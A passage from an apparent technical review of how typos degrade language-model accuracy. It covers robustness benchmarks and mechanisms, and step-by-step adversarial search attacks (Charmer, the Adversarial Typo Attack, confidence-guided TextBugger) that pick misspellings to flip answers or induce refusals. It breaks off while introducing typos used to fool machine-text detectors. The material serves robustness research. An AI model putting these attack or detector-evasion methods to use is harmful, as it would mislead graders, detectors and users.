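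A match could be a by-product that the model never uses, so Yang and colleagues subtracted from the internal states the part that pointed towards the recovered word. Accuracy fell sharply when they did this from the early layers onwards, but hardly changed when they began in the late ones. They also tested *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws information from other tokens while processing one of them. Blocking attention between letters of the same word in the early layers reduced both recovery and accuracy. These results are causal evidence that the models assemble words early and then depend on them. But the letters in these tests always spelled a real word, unlike those in "favorlte".

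### Same letters, different boundaries

A typo changes both the spelling and the token boundaries. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) changed only the boundaries, a process they call *retokenization*. If a vocabulary contains "prob" and "able" as well as "probable", the model can receive the word as one token or two with the same spelling.

Their main model was OLMo-2-7B, released in 2024. In one experiment they gave it a passage split at unusual token boundaries, followed by the same passage split normally, and measured how well it predicted the second copy. The average surprise per token (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token) was about 2.5 without the first copy and about 0.06 with it, so the model had clearly recognised the text.

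Even when models recognised a text, they did not always work with it equally well. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, models failed more often with retokenized prompts than with misspelled ones, and more often with either than with normal prompts. Unfamiliar token boundaries can therefore cause failures even when every letter is right. The comparison can't show how much of a typo's damage comes from changed boundaries, because the two treatments differed in strength. Jain and colleagues confined the typos to the written description of each task, and retokenization lengthened the prompts more than the typos did.

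They also followed the model through its training. As training progressed, each treatment shifted the model's internal states less in every layer they plotted except the last, where the shift grew. The model failed less often on retokenized prompts as it got better at programming in general, and failures dropped markedly when the developers began training it to follow instructions.

### One misspelled word in ten

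The most detailed measurements of ordinary typos come from *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *PromptRobust*. They chose words at random and made one typo in each, either replacing a letter with a neighbour on the keyboard ("explain" becomes "expkain") or swapping two adjacent letters ("problem" becomes "porblem"). For comparison, they inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know", which lengthen a prompt without misspelling any word. They altered 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the words.

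The four tests were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (choosing the better of two ways to do a practical task), HellaSwag (choosing the best of four continuations of a text) and GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems). Three of the main models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, date from 2024, and Qwen3.5-9B dates from 2026. The table gives their mean accuracy at the 10% rate, calculated from the published figures for each model.

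| Test | Clean | Keyboard errors | Letter swaps | Fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 85.9% | 76.7% | 78.7% | 85.8% |
| PIQA | 79.7% | 63.3% | 63.4% | 79.0% |
| HellaSwag | 61.6% | 48.0% | 46.7% | 61.8% |
| GSM8K | 68.6% | 55.7% | 44.4% | 68.2% |

Fillers had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues conclude that multi-step arithmetic is the most vulnerable task. With swapped letters, accuracy on GSM8K, the arithmetic test, fell by 24 points, far more than on the other tests, but with keyboard errors PIQA lost more than GSM8K. Guessing also hides some of the damage on the multiple-choice tests. At the 30% rate, accuracy on PIQA fell to between 45% and 54%, about the level of random guessing. GSM8K has no options to guess from, and its average accuracy fell to 19% with keyboard errors and 11% with swaps.

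Gemma-2-9B allows a rough comparison with the letter-by-letter experiment. Breaking every correctly spelled word into letters lowered its scores by at most 7.8 points, while misspelling one word in ten lowered them by 17 to 22 points on PIQA and HellaSwag. The tests were different, but the gap suggests that wrong letters do more harm than just splitting words in unfamiliar places.

Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from 2024, did better. It lost only one point on GSM8K with keyboard errors, though it lost 13 with swaps, and its accuracy on BoolQ hardly changed. It was tested on 100 questions per test, compared with 1,000 for the smaller models.

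### Typos that change the numbers

The swaps in this experiment could hit numerals as well as words. A reader can still recognize "porblem" as "problem", but changing 48 to 84 creates a different arithmetic problem, and a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong. Zhu and colleagues examined 237 cases in which a model had answered the unaltered GSM8K problem correctly. When a swap hit a numeral, 77% of the answers became wrong, compared with 33% when it didn't.

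Numerals probably also explain why swaps hurt strong models much more than keyboard errors did on GSM8K. GPT-4o, from 2024, lost 4 points with keyboard errors and 18 with swaps. GPT-5.4, from 2026, lost 4 and 15 points with its reasoning turned off.

Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, left numerals unchanged and found much smaller losses. They tested five models from 2024 and 2025 with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and altered only the wording of the question, not any answer options. Hitting a neighbouring key lowered GSM8K scores by 4.2 points, while swapping letters, now the milder error, lowered them by 1.9. Dropping a space or doubling a letter lowered them by a point or less. Some of these losses are close to noise, since 7.5% of answers changed between correct and incorrect when the researchers scored the same clean question twice.

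Hu and colleagues also varied the number of errors. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of the words contained an error and then fell, with losses of 30 to 40 points on GSM8K once every word contained one. Three errors in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as one error in each of 50%. Similarly, people can usually read a word with one wrong letter but may not be able to read a word with three.

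Protecting numerals can't explain the whole difference between the two studies, because a third of the answers flipped even when the swaps missed every numeral. The size of the effect also varies between Zhu and colleagues' own experiments. In their main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 69.8% on GSM8K to 51.8% with keyboard errors and 42.0% with swaps. In a second run, with the same model, the same 10% rate and 500 problems, it fell from 69.4% to 64.2% with keyboard errors and 68.2% with swaps. The gap between the runs is too wide to be due to chance alone. The second run is close to what Hu and colleagues found, which is a reason to treat the larger losses as the high end of the range for typos at this rate.

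### Does diverted attention cause the errors?

Zhu and colleagues explain the losses by what they call *attention diversion*. A typo splits a word into rare fragments, which draw attention away from the useful parts of the prompt and make the answer worse. In one arithmetic problem, keyboard errors lengthened the prompt from 48 tokens to 63, the damaged fragments received 67% of the attention in the layers examined, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 4 instead of 14.

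The raw share overstates the diversion, because the same words would have received some attention even if spelled correctly. In a check from another of their experiments, the damaged words received 12.1% of the attention, compared with 7.9% for the same words in the clean text.

Several tests provide weaker evidence than they appear to that fragmentation causes the errors. The 500-problem run compared keyboard errors with neutral padding that made the prompts equally long. Accuracy was 64.2% with the typos and 66.2% with the padding, a difference well within sampling error, and accuracy was higher with swapped letters than with the padding. A statistical analysis of 4,160 cases found that answers were more likely to become wrong the more a prompt had fragmented, but it pooled prompts with 5% to 30% of their words misspelled. A prompt with more typos has both more fragments and more illegible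 words, so either could explain the correlation.

Other results suggest that fragmentation alone does not explain the loss of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B text with the kind of errors that scanning software makes when it confuses similar characters. These errors split words into more pieces than swaps did, yet accuracy on GSM8K was 91%, compared with 79% for swaps and 95% for clean text. The researchers suggest that such fragments had appeared in the model's training data.

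Better evidence comes from experiments that intervened inside the models. When Zhu and colleagues reduced the attention paid to unusual tokens, accuracy fell, by up to 31 points on GSM8K. The models evidently need to attend to the fragments to infer the intended words. The researchers also ran each model on a clean problem and on a version with swapped letters, then copied the clean run's attention pattern, its token vectors, or both into the damaged run. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each repair recovered, with negative numbers where the repair reduced accuracy further.

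| What they restored | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Token vectors only | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

With 100 problems per model, the margins of error are wide, especially for Qwen, which had lost the least accuracy. Still, if diverted attention were the main cause, restoring it should have helped, and it helped none of the four models. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the damage to the tokens and the damage to attention are bound together. Restoring both nearly recreates the clean prompt, so the recovery in the last row is unsurprising. It shows that the models could still do the arithmetic, but not that diverted attention had stopped them.

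Which text a typo corrupts matters much more. Zhu and colleagues took arithmetic problems that contained an irrelevant sentence and swapped letters either in the material needed for the answer or in the same amount of irrelevant text. Accuracy fell by 21 points in the first case and by 2.5 in the second, although attention shifted towards the fragments in both. Because the experiment controlled where the errors fell, it supports the causal claim that typos do harm when they destroy information that the model needs and can't find elsewhere. There is only weak evidence that the shift in attention is a separate cause of harm.

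Hu and colleagues reached a similar idea in a different way. Across 18 kinds of altered input, accuracy fell more when fewer of the question's original tokens survived (the correlation between survival and the change in accuracy was 0.79). The number of new tokens had little relation to the drop. Most of the 18 kinds imitated dictated speech rather than typing, and several rewrote the whole question, so this too is a correlation across very different changes.

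In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced the effects of six kinds of damage to encyclopedia text through the layers of four versions of GPT-2, from 2019, and two small Qwen2.5 models, from 2024. In GPT-2, typos and random characters made the internal states less similar to those for clean text than replaced words or shuffled tokens did. But a typo usually adds tokens, so the fortieth token of the damaged text may belong to a different word from the fortieth token of the clean text. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measure mixes this displacement with real changes in what the model represents, so the study does not settle how much typos change those representations.

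The amounts of damage are also hard to compare, because one condition altered 5% of *characters* and another altered 5% of *words*. In text made up of five-letter words, altering 5% of characters would damage about 23% of the words. Chan and colleagues copied internal states from clean runs into damaged ones only for replaced and shuffled tokens, because the method needs both texts to have the same number of tokens. Their findings on attention under typos are therefore correlational.

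### When the model reasons first

Many recent models have a thinking mode, in which they write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Zhu and colleagues found that typos lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy more with reasoning set to high than with it off, even though reasoning could give the model time to work out what a garbled word meant. Averaged over the four tests, keyboard errors in 10% of the words lowered accuracy by 0.147 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with high reasoning and by 0.093 with reasoning off.

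| Test | Reasoning off: clean → keyboard errors | Reasoning on: clean → keyboard errors |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88% → 77% | 89% → 70% |
| PIQA | 95% → 79% | 91% → 83% |
| HellaSwag | 83% → 77% | 86% → 63% |
| GSM8K | 97% → 93% | 96% → 87% |

Each test had 100 questions, so the two averages amount to a net loss of 37 correct answers across 400 questions with reasoning off and 59 with it on. HellaSwag accounts for 17 of the 22 extra losses, while on PIQA reasoning halved the loss. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps, but they could not inspect GPT-5.4's internals to check.

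Hu and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model whose thinking mode can be turned on or off. On 164 GSM8K problems, thinking cut the loss caused by neighbouring-key errors from 6.8 points to 1.8, and the loss caused by random wrong letters from 7.3 points to nothing measurable. This may be partly because they left numerals unchanged, since reasoning can recover "sheets" from "sehets" but can't recover 48 from 84. That doesn't explain GPT-5.4's 23-point loss on HellaSwag, where few answers depend on numbers. Whether reasoning helps probably depends on the model and the task, but the evidence is limited to one model on each side and small samples.

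Japanese results fall between the two. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) tested eleven models, three of them reasoning models based on the 2025 model GPT-OSS-20B. By their figures, these three lost about 8% of their accuracy to swapped letters and 11% to replaced ones, almost the same proportions as the other eight.

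### Typos in other languages

Japanese typists usually enter a word in Roman letters, and software converts it into Japanese script, so one wrong keystroke can change the whole written word. Typing "sanak" for "sanka" (participation) gives a meaningless mixture of Chinese characters and the letter "k". Mibayashi and Ohshima simulated such errors in 384 multiple-choice questions. They altered 10% of the eligible words or characters and left the answer options unchanged.

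| Error | Mean accuracy of eleven models |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Swapped keystrokes | 56.2% |
| Replaced keystroke | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same pronunciation | 60.5% |
| English word partly converted into Japanese script | 60.9% |
| Letters and digits in wide form | 61.0% |

Some errors that look drastic are harmless. In a Japanese question about game consoles, one error replaced the word for "currently" with a homophone meaning "original sin", and a model still answered correctly. The replacement is a real word, and the question was clear without "currently". As in English, the damage seems to depend on whether the missing information appears elsewhere in the text.

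*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve languages on 18 open models from 2024 and 2025. Its program, MulTypo, bases typos on each language's keyboard layout, alters longer words more often and leaves numbers unchanged, whether in digits or in words. The table shows the percentage of the original score that each family of models lost when 10% of the words contained a typo, with gains shown as negative numbers.

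| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| German | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| French | 2.8 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Greek | −0.2 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Arabic | 9.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Hindi | 9.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| Bengali | 10.6 | 17.5 | 5.9 |
| Russian | 11.9 | 4.7 | 15.8 |

Scores generally fell less in languages written in the Latin alphabet. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the amount of training text and the familiarity of the script, though Russian did badly despite having plenty of text. The languages did not all have the same set of tests, so small differences between rows mean little. OLMo's modest loss in Bengali doesn't show that it is robust, since its score on clean text was only 20.3.

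When many words were misspelled, realistic typos did much less harm than unrealistic ones. With 70% of words misspelled, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 38.8 on multilingual school arithmetic when the typos came from MulTypo and 12.0 when they came from a simpler program that ignored keyboard layout. Human raters judged two-thirds of MulTypo's English sentences natural, against about a third of the simpler program's. Common human errors also appear in the text that models learn from, which may be why the realistic typos did less harm. Zhu and colleagues' Chinese test used errors that no typist would make, replacing characters with their neighbours in the Unicode numbering. Llama-3.3-70B's score on school arithmetic fell from 94% to 64%.

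### Which tasks and models suffer most

In the multilingual tests, typos did the least harm when models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Qwen3's score on this task barely changed with typos in 10% of the words, and even the mostly English OLMo models lost less than 10 points with typos in 70%. School arithmetic was among the worst affected tasks, with Qwen3 falling from about 40 to about 27 at the highest typo rate. Scores on competition mathematics declined similarly. MulTypo leaves numbers intact, so altered figures can't explain these declines.

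When there are few misspellings, the ranking is less clear. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, neighbouring-key errors lowered scores by 4.2 points on GSM8K and 4.1 on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, but only 1.5 on programming tasks. Typos can also make models less accurate at sorting requests into categories, such as setting an alarm or playing music. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports a test of 41 models on 500 such requests, in which typos reduced accuracy more than removing punctuation, swapping neighbouring words or writing everything in lower case. Qwen2-7B, from 2024, had the highest accuracy on clean requests, but lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B.

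Larger models usually lose a smaller fraction of their score, but not always. With typos in 10% of the words, the smallest Gemma 3 model in Zhao and colleagues' tests lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest and largest models both lost 5.7%, while the one in between lost 8.2%. *LANTERN* (2026), which tested open models on harder questions, found no clear link with size. On a test of reasoning about long stories, Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024, had the largest drop, 9.8%, while two smaller models improved slightly. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, showing models more worked examples or training them to follow instructions did not reliably make them more resistant to typos.

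The newest models in these studies, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, all date from 2026, and misspellings hurt all three. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Google's Gemini model and Qwen3-235B, from 2025, on typos that altered individual letters within Korean syllable blocks. Both models lost more accuracy to these typos than to missing spaces, even though Qwen3-235B is more than ten times the size of any model in the Japanese and multilingual tests.

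## Searching for the misspelling that makes a prompt fail

DeepWordBug and TextBugger search for harmful misspellings using a classifier's confidence score. A chatbot returns text, so an attacker needs some other number to guide the same kind of search.

### What replaces the confidence score

Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt asks for a one-word label, the probabilities of the permitted labels can serve as confidence scores. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used them in Charmer, their attack program from 2024. For a text $S$ with correct label $y$, Charmer tries to raise

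$$\mathcal{L}(S, y) = \max_{\hat{y} \neq y} P(\hat{y} \mid S) - P(y \mid S),$$

the probability of the strongest wrong label minus that of the correct one. Suppose a model gives "positive" 0.80 and "negative" 0.15 for a favourable review, so that the difference is −0.65. A misspelling that shifts the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.35 raises it to −0.25. The answer is still "positive", but Charmer keeps the misspelling and looks for another. The answer flips when the difference passes zero. This works only for tasks with a fixed set of answers, and the attacker must be able to see the probabilities.

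An attacker who can see only the model's text output can ask the model how sure it is. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, adapted TextBugger to do this. The model answers a multiple-choice question with something like "A, 80%", and the program deletes each word in turn to see which deletion lowers the percentage most. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) uses the same signal to choose replacement words instead of misspellings.

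A model's stated confidence is only a rough guide for the search. When GPT-3.5 answered questions about common misconceptions directly, its average confidence was about 95%, and the adapted TextBugger lowered it on only 3.5% of the questions. When the model had to break its answer into steps and rate its confidence in each, the attack lowered its overall confidence on about half of the questions.

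*Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that measures how likely the model is to reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question" and picks typos that make this reply more likely. The same target sentence works for any question, so the attacker doesn't have to specify a wrong answer. But the attack requires white-box access because it uses the model's gradients.

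### Instruction or question

The attacks also differ in which part of the prompt they misspell. Charmer edits only the sample, and Gan and colleagues edit the question and any answer options, leaving the worked examples and the phrase "Let's think step by step" alone. Obadinma and Zhu tried the question, the general instructions and the worked example. In PromptRobust, Zhu and colleagues edited only the instruction. For an instruction $P$, samples $x$ with correct answers $y$, and a permitted alteration $\delta$, they looked for

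$$\max_{\delta} \sum_{(x,y)} \mathcal{L}\big(f([P+\delta,\, x]),\, y\big),$$

where $f$ is the model, the brackets join instruction and sample, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error.

Summing over samples requires many queries, because the attacker has to try each candidate misspelling on the whole set. Attacking one instruction took about 100 passes through the dataset on average. Zhu and colleagues typically used 200 samples per task for ChatGPT, so a single misspelled instruction would require about 20,000 answers. They judged a search on GPT-4 too costly and instead gave it the instructions they had misspelled for ChatGPT.

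### PromptRobust: 4,788 attacked instructions

PromptRobust, which Zhu and colleagues first called PromptBench, covers eight tasks, including sentiment, grammar, translation, reading comprehension and mathematics, across 13 datasets. They started with nine models but dropped three that could barely do the tasks even with unaltered instructions. The other six date from 2022 and 2023, so the scores are out of date.

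For each model and dataset, the researchers wrote instructions that described the task and others that gave the model a role, such as "sentiment analysis tool". They used both kinds with and without three worked examples, making four types. They then applied seven attacks to the three best instructions of each type. Twelve instructions, 13 datasets, five directly attacked models and seven attacks give 5,460 combinations. Vicuna and Llama 2 produced meaningless output on four datasets, and excluding those cases leaves the published total of 4,788 prompts. Only two of the seven attacks misspell words, so 1,368 of these prompts are character-level attacks.

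Both character-level attacks came from TextAttack. DeepWordBug had a maximum edit distance of 30, and TextBugger had to keep the computed sentence similarity at 0.8 or above. Neither could alter the same word twice. The limit of 30 hardly restricts an attack on text this short. One sentiment instruction has 14 words, so swapping two letters in every word, at two edits per swap, would take only 28 edits.

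Of the other attacks, TextFooler and BertAttack replace whole words with words meant to have the same meaning. CheckList appends a random string of letters and digits, and StressTest appends phrases such as "and true is true". The last attack rewords the instruction by translating versions of it from six other languages into English. The table gives the average performance drop rate for each attack.

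| Model | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | BertAttack | CheckList | StressTest | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Llama 2-13B | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| ChatGPT | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
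| GPT-4 (prompts made for ChatGPT) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.27 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Published average | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The published averages for the two character-level attacks, 0.21 and 0.17, describe none of the six models well. Vicuna and Llama 2 lost a large part of their scores, while the other four lost between 2% and 14%. (The published averages are also lower than the plain means of the six rows, which are 0.30 for TextBugger and 0.23 for DeepWordBug.)

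Vicuna's results are weak evidence about the effect of misspellings. With clean instructions it labelled only 21% of the film-review samples correctly, when guessing between the two labels would have got about half of them right, so it must often have failed to give a valid label. A model that barely follows a correctly spelled instruction can lose most of its already low score after almost any change.

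The same two models, Vicuna and Llama 2, distort the comparison between tasks. Character-level attacks seemed to do little harm in translation and reading comprehension, with drop rates of 0.05 to 0.10, and much more in tests of grammar and inference, where rates reached 0.40. But Zhu and colleagues left Vicuna and Llama 2 out of the translation, reading comprehension and mathematics tests, so the low averages on those tasks come only from the more robust models.

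Worked examples seem to have helped. Across all seven attacks, the drop rate was about 0.33 for instructions without examples and 0.21 for those with three. The examples show the model what to do even when the instruction is damaged.

### Misspelled instructions rarely transferred

Zhu and colleagues also tested the most damaging instructions found for one model on other models. On every model except Vicuna, the misspelled instructions had average drop rates between −0.01 and 0.04. Results on Vicuna varied widely. The instructions TextBugger had misspelled to attack UL2 produced a rate of −0.84, meaning Vicuna scored nearly twice as high with the misspellings as without them.

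GPT-4's low drop rates may therefore mean that it understood the misspelled instructions, or that the misspellings were harmful only to ChatGPT. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility. In a further test, they combined the misspelled instructions used on ChatGPT with samples from AdvGLUE, a collection of texts that other researchers had altered to make models fail. GPT-4 got 66.9% of these samples right with clean instructions, 64.3% with DeepWordBug's and 57.8% with TextBugger's, so the misspellings sometimes lowered its accuracy too.

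### Charmer: a more thorough search

DeepWordBug and TextBugger rank the words once and then work down the list. Charmer ranks individual positions in the text, including the gaps between characters, and ranks them again after every edit. It works as follows:

1. Put a space at each position in turn, or delete the space if there already is one, and record how the difference between the label probabilities changes.
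2. Keep the 20 positions where the change did most to favour a wrong label.
3. At each of these, try every character in the alphabet as well as deletion, and keep the single best edit.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise start again from the edited text, up to a limit of ten edits (20 for news items).

On SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts, an average text has about 214 positions and the alphabet has 55 symbols. Each edit therefore takes about 214 + 20 × 56 = 1,334 queries, while trying every symbol at every position would take about 12,000. A faster version, Charmer-Fast, keeps only one position instead of 20. For Llama 2, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used Charmer-Fast and saved more time by finding the most important tokens first.

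The table compares attack success rates, with the average edit distance in brackets. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and in RTE it is to decide whether one text follows from another.

| Model and test | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | Charmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 81.4% (3.7) | 68.5% (6.0) | 100.0% (1.5) |
| BERT, AG's News | 60.5% (11.8) | 50.9% (19.8) | 98.5% (3.7) |
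| Llama 2-7B, SST-2 | 50.8% (5.2) | 41.9% (9.0) | 95.5% (2.6) |
| Llama 2-7B, QNLI | 49.9% (3.9) | 58.9% (10.6) | 93.5% (2.4) |
| Llama 2-7B, RTE | 51.0% (2.7) | 79.6% (7.8) | 97.1% (1.7) |

When an attack finds no misspelling that makes a model fail, a stronger attack may still find one. On SST-2, DeepWordBug failed on about half of Llama 2's correct answers, while Charmer, using half as many edits, failed on fewer than 5%. DeepWordBug also exaggerates the difference between models. Its success rate was 50.8% against Llama 2 and 81.4% against BERT, which makes Llama 2 look much more robust, but Charmer-Fast's rates were 95.5% and 100%.

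The same caution applies to the low drop rates in PromptRobust, which come from the two weaker attacks. Charmer doesn't disprove those rates, though, because it misspells the sample rather than the instruction.

Charmer's advantage comes partly from having more edits to choose from. It most often inserts punctuation marks and other symbols, whereas DeepWordBug inserts random letters. Its method of choosing positions also helps, since with one edit allowed, the attack succeeded much less often when Abad Rocamora and colleagues picked the same number of candidate positions at random. Like the misspelled instructions in PromptRobust, Charmer's texts were much less effective against models other than the one they were made for.

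### Typing errors that break step-by-step reasoning

Charmer only works when there is a label to flip, but Gan and colleagues wanted typos that introduce errors into a model's step-by-step solution, so they built the Adversarial Typo Attack (ATA). It uses gradients to find the most influential words in a question, then makes a batch of copies, each with one random typo in one of those words. Each typo imitates a keyboard slip, which can be a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space. ATA keeps the copy that makes the model most likely to reply "Sorry" and repeats until it has made the required number of edits.

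The researchers ran ATA directly on four small models. They then gave larger models the questions that ATA had misspelled for Mistral-7B, and released these questions as the R²ATA benchmark. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test.

| Model | Clean | 1 edit | 2 edits | 4 edits | 8 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Attacked directly* | | | | | |
| Gemma-2B | 15.1 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
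| Llama 2-7B | 27.3 | 21.8 | 19.7 | 14.7 | 10.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.7 | 38.6 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 39.9 | 38.7 | 36.8 | 29.8 | 23.1 |
| *Given Mistral-7B's questions* | | | | | |
| Vicuna-33B | 38.2 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 26.4 | 22.5 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 68.5 | 66.7 | 62.8 | 57.9 | 53.4 |
| ChatGPT | 72 | 68 | 66 | 62 | 58 |
| GPT-4 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 84 | 81 |

Eight edits reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy on arithmetic by more than half. Its accuracy fell less on the other two tests, from 50.0% to 34.6% on a mixed set of reasoning puzzles (BBH) and from 54.6% to 42.7% on multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU). In one arithmetic problem, "yar" for "year" and "haas" for "has" led a model to confuse the number of novels written this year with last year's, and the error carried through every later step.

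These typos transferred much better than PromptRobust's. Four typos chosen for a different model lowered Vicuna-33B's GSM8K score by about 12 points. A likely reason is that these typos fell in the questions, while PromptRobust's fell in the instructions. An instruction to choose between "positive" and "negative" is easy to guess even when damaged, but an arithmetic question often gives each fact only once. On GSM8K, ATA's frequent targets included "two", "each", "many" and "total", words that largely determine the calculation.

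Gan and colleagues attribute GPT-4's small drops in score to human-like comprehension. Their test doesn't go far enough to support that, because ATA never searched for typos that would fool GPT-4. Even typos chosen to fool other models lowered GPT-4's GSM8K score by 7 points at eight edits, though on a sample of only 100 questions.

### Searched and random typos at equal numbers of edits

Gan and colleagues also made four edits at random, the same number as in the search and with the same kinds of typo. This is the fairest available test of what the search contributes. The figures are mean accuracy on the three tests.

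| Model | Clean | Four random edits | Four searched edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 47.5% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 45.3% | 45.0% | 37.0% |
| Vicuna-33B (typos chosen for Mistral-7B) | 49.8% | 49.2% | 40.1% |

Random typos lowered the scores of Gemma-7B and Vicuna-33B by less than one point, while typos chosen by search lowered them by 8 and 10 points. (Gan and colleagues report the larger drop for Gemma as 6.3 points, but their averages differ by 8.3.) A few typos in the wrong places can therefore substantially lower the score of a model that is barely affected by the same number of random ones.

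The same experiment included PromptBench's version of DeepWordBug, which lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. DeepWordBug misspelled the instruction while ATA misspelled the question, so the difference in their results could come from where they made the edits as well as from how well they searched.

Ranking words may matter less than trying many versions. Obadinma and Zhu compared their adapted TextBugger with a simpler attack that repeatedly tries random typos and checks the model's stated confidence. The simpler attack is still a search, because it queries the target model. Across twelve combinations of test and question format on Llama-3-8B, TextBugger lowered the model's confidence on an average of 35% of questions, and repeated random typos did so on 38%. The random typos also changed over half of the originally correct answers, compared with 38% for TextBugger. Obadinma and Zhu counted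 attempts rather than edits, so the random attack may have altered more letters.

### Whether the prompts keep their meaning

Zhu and colleagues showed five volunteers 100 of PromptRobust's altered instructions beside the originals. On average, the volunteers accepted at least 85% as having the same meaning. They accepted an instruction with "deciRe" for "decide" and "grammXatically" for "grammatically", but rejected one in which a word-level attack had turned "choose between" into "pause between". The test was lenient, because seeing the original makes a damaged sentence easier to read.

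Word-level attacks produced the largest performance drops in PromptRobust, but some of their replacements change the task. TextFooler, for example, turned "calculate the answer" into "calculate the address". Misspellings usually leave the intended word recognisable. When Zhu and colleagues removed the prompts that people had found unacceptable, the average drop rates of the character-level attacks rose slightly, to 0.23 for TextBugger and 0.20 for DeepWordBug, so lost meaning doesn't explain those drops.

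Charmer makes fewer edits, but some of them change the meaning of the text. In one inference test it changed "not able to be searched" to "Got able to be searched", which removes the negation that the correct label depends on. In another it changed "likes" to "Yikes". Abad Rocamora and colleagues report high computed similarity between the original and altered texts, but a similarity score can stay high even when an edit removes a "not". In some of Charmer's successes, the model therefore probably gave a reasonable answer to the changed text, and a success rate near 100% overstates the number of true errors.

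Some of the typos in R²ATA are hard to notice, while others are confusing. Extra spaces were the most common edit, and a reader would hardly notice one between two words. By the fourth edit, however, a stick of jerky in a question about the price of beef jerky has become a stick of "jer kg", where "kg" looks like a unit of weight. Gan and colleagues call the typos likely imperceptible because the altered prompts overlap heavily with the originals, but finding out whether people notice the typos would require asking readers.

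### Few searches on recent models

No published study seems to have tested a search-based character-level attack on a model released in 2025 or 2026. Obadinma and Zhu published their attack in July 2025, but they tested it on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with checks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, all released in 2024 or earlier. The success rates above therefore can't be used to judge how robust today's models are.

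In 2026, Zhu and colleagues, the separate group that studied diverted attention, found that random typos still lower GPT-5.4's accuracy. A complete search over the same typos would lower it at least as much, but how much more is unknown. We can't estimate the difference from the random results, because the gap between random and searched typos varies by model. Mistral-7B lost several times as much accuracy to searched typos as to random ones, and Gemma-7B lost almost none until the typos were chosen by search.

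Attacking a closed model would also be harder than attacking Llama 2. Without label probabilities or gradients, an attacker would have to choose typos using the model's stated confidence or develop them on a surrogate model. The older results suggest that a surrogate works better for misspelling questions than for misspelling instructions.

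## Misspellings added to text a model has written

The misspellings described so far are in the text a model receives. Misspellings added to its output can mislead only the next reader, so making the writing model more robust wouldn't help. That reader may be a detector of machine-written text, a program that checks for a hidden watermark, a model that grades the answer, or another agent in a multi-agent simulation.

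### Why a typo looks human to a detector

A *trained detector* is a classifier that has learned from texts labelled as human or machine-written. A *statistical detector* needs no such training. It uses an existing language model to measure how predictable a text is, because language models tend to choose probable words and people are less predictable. The simplest version, called log-likelihood, averages the logarithm of the probability that the scoring model gives each token:

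$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

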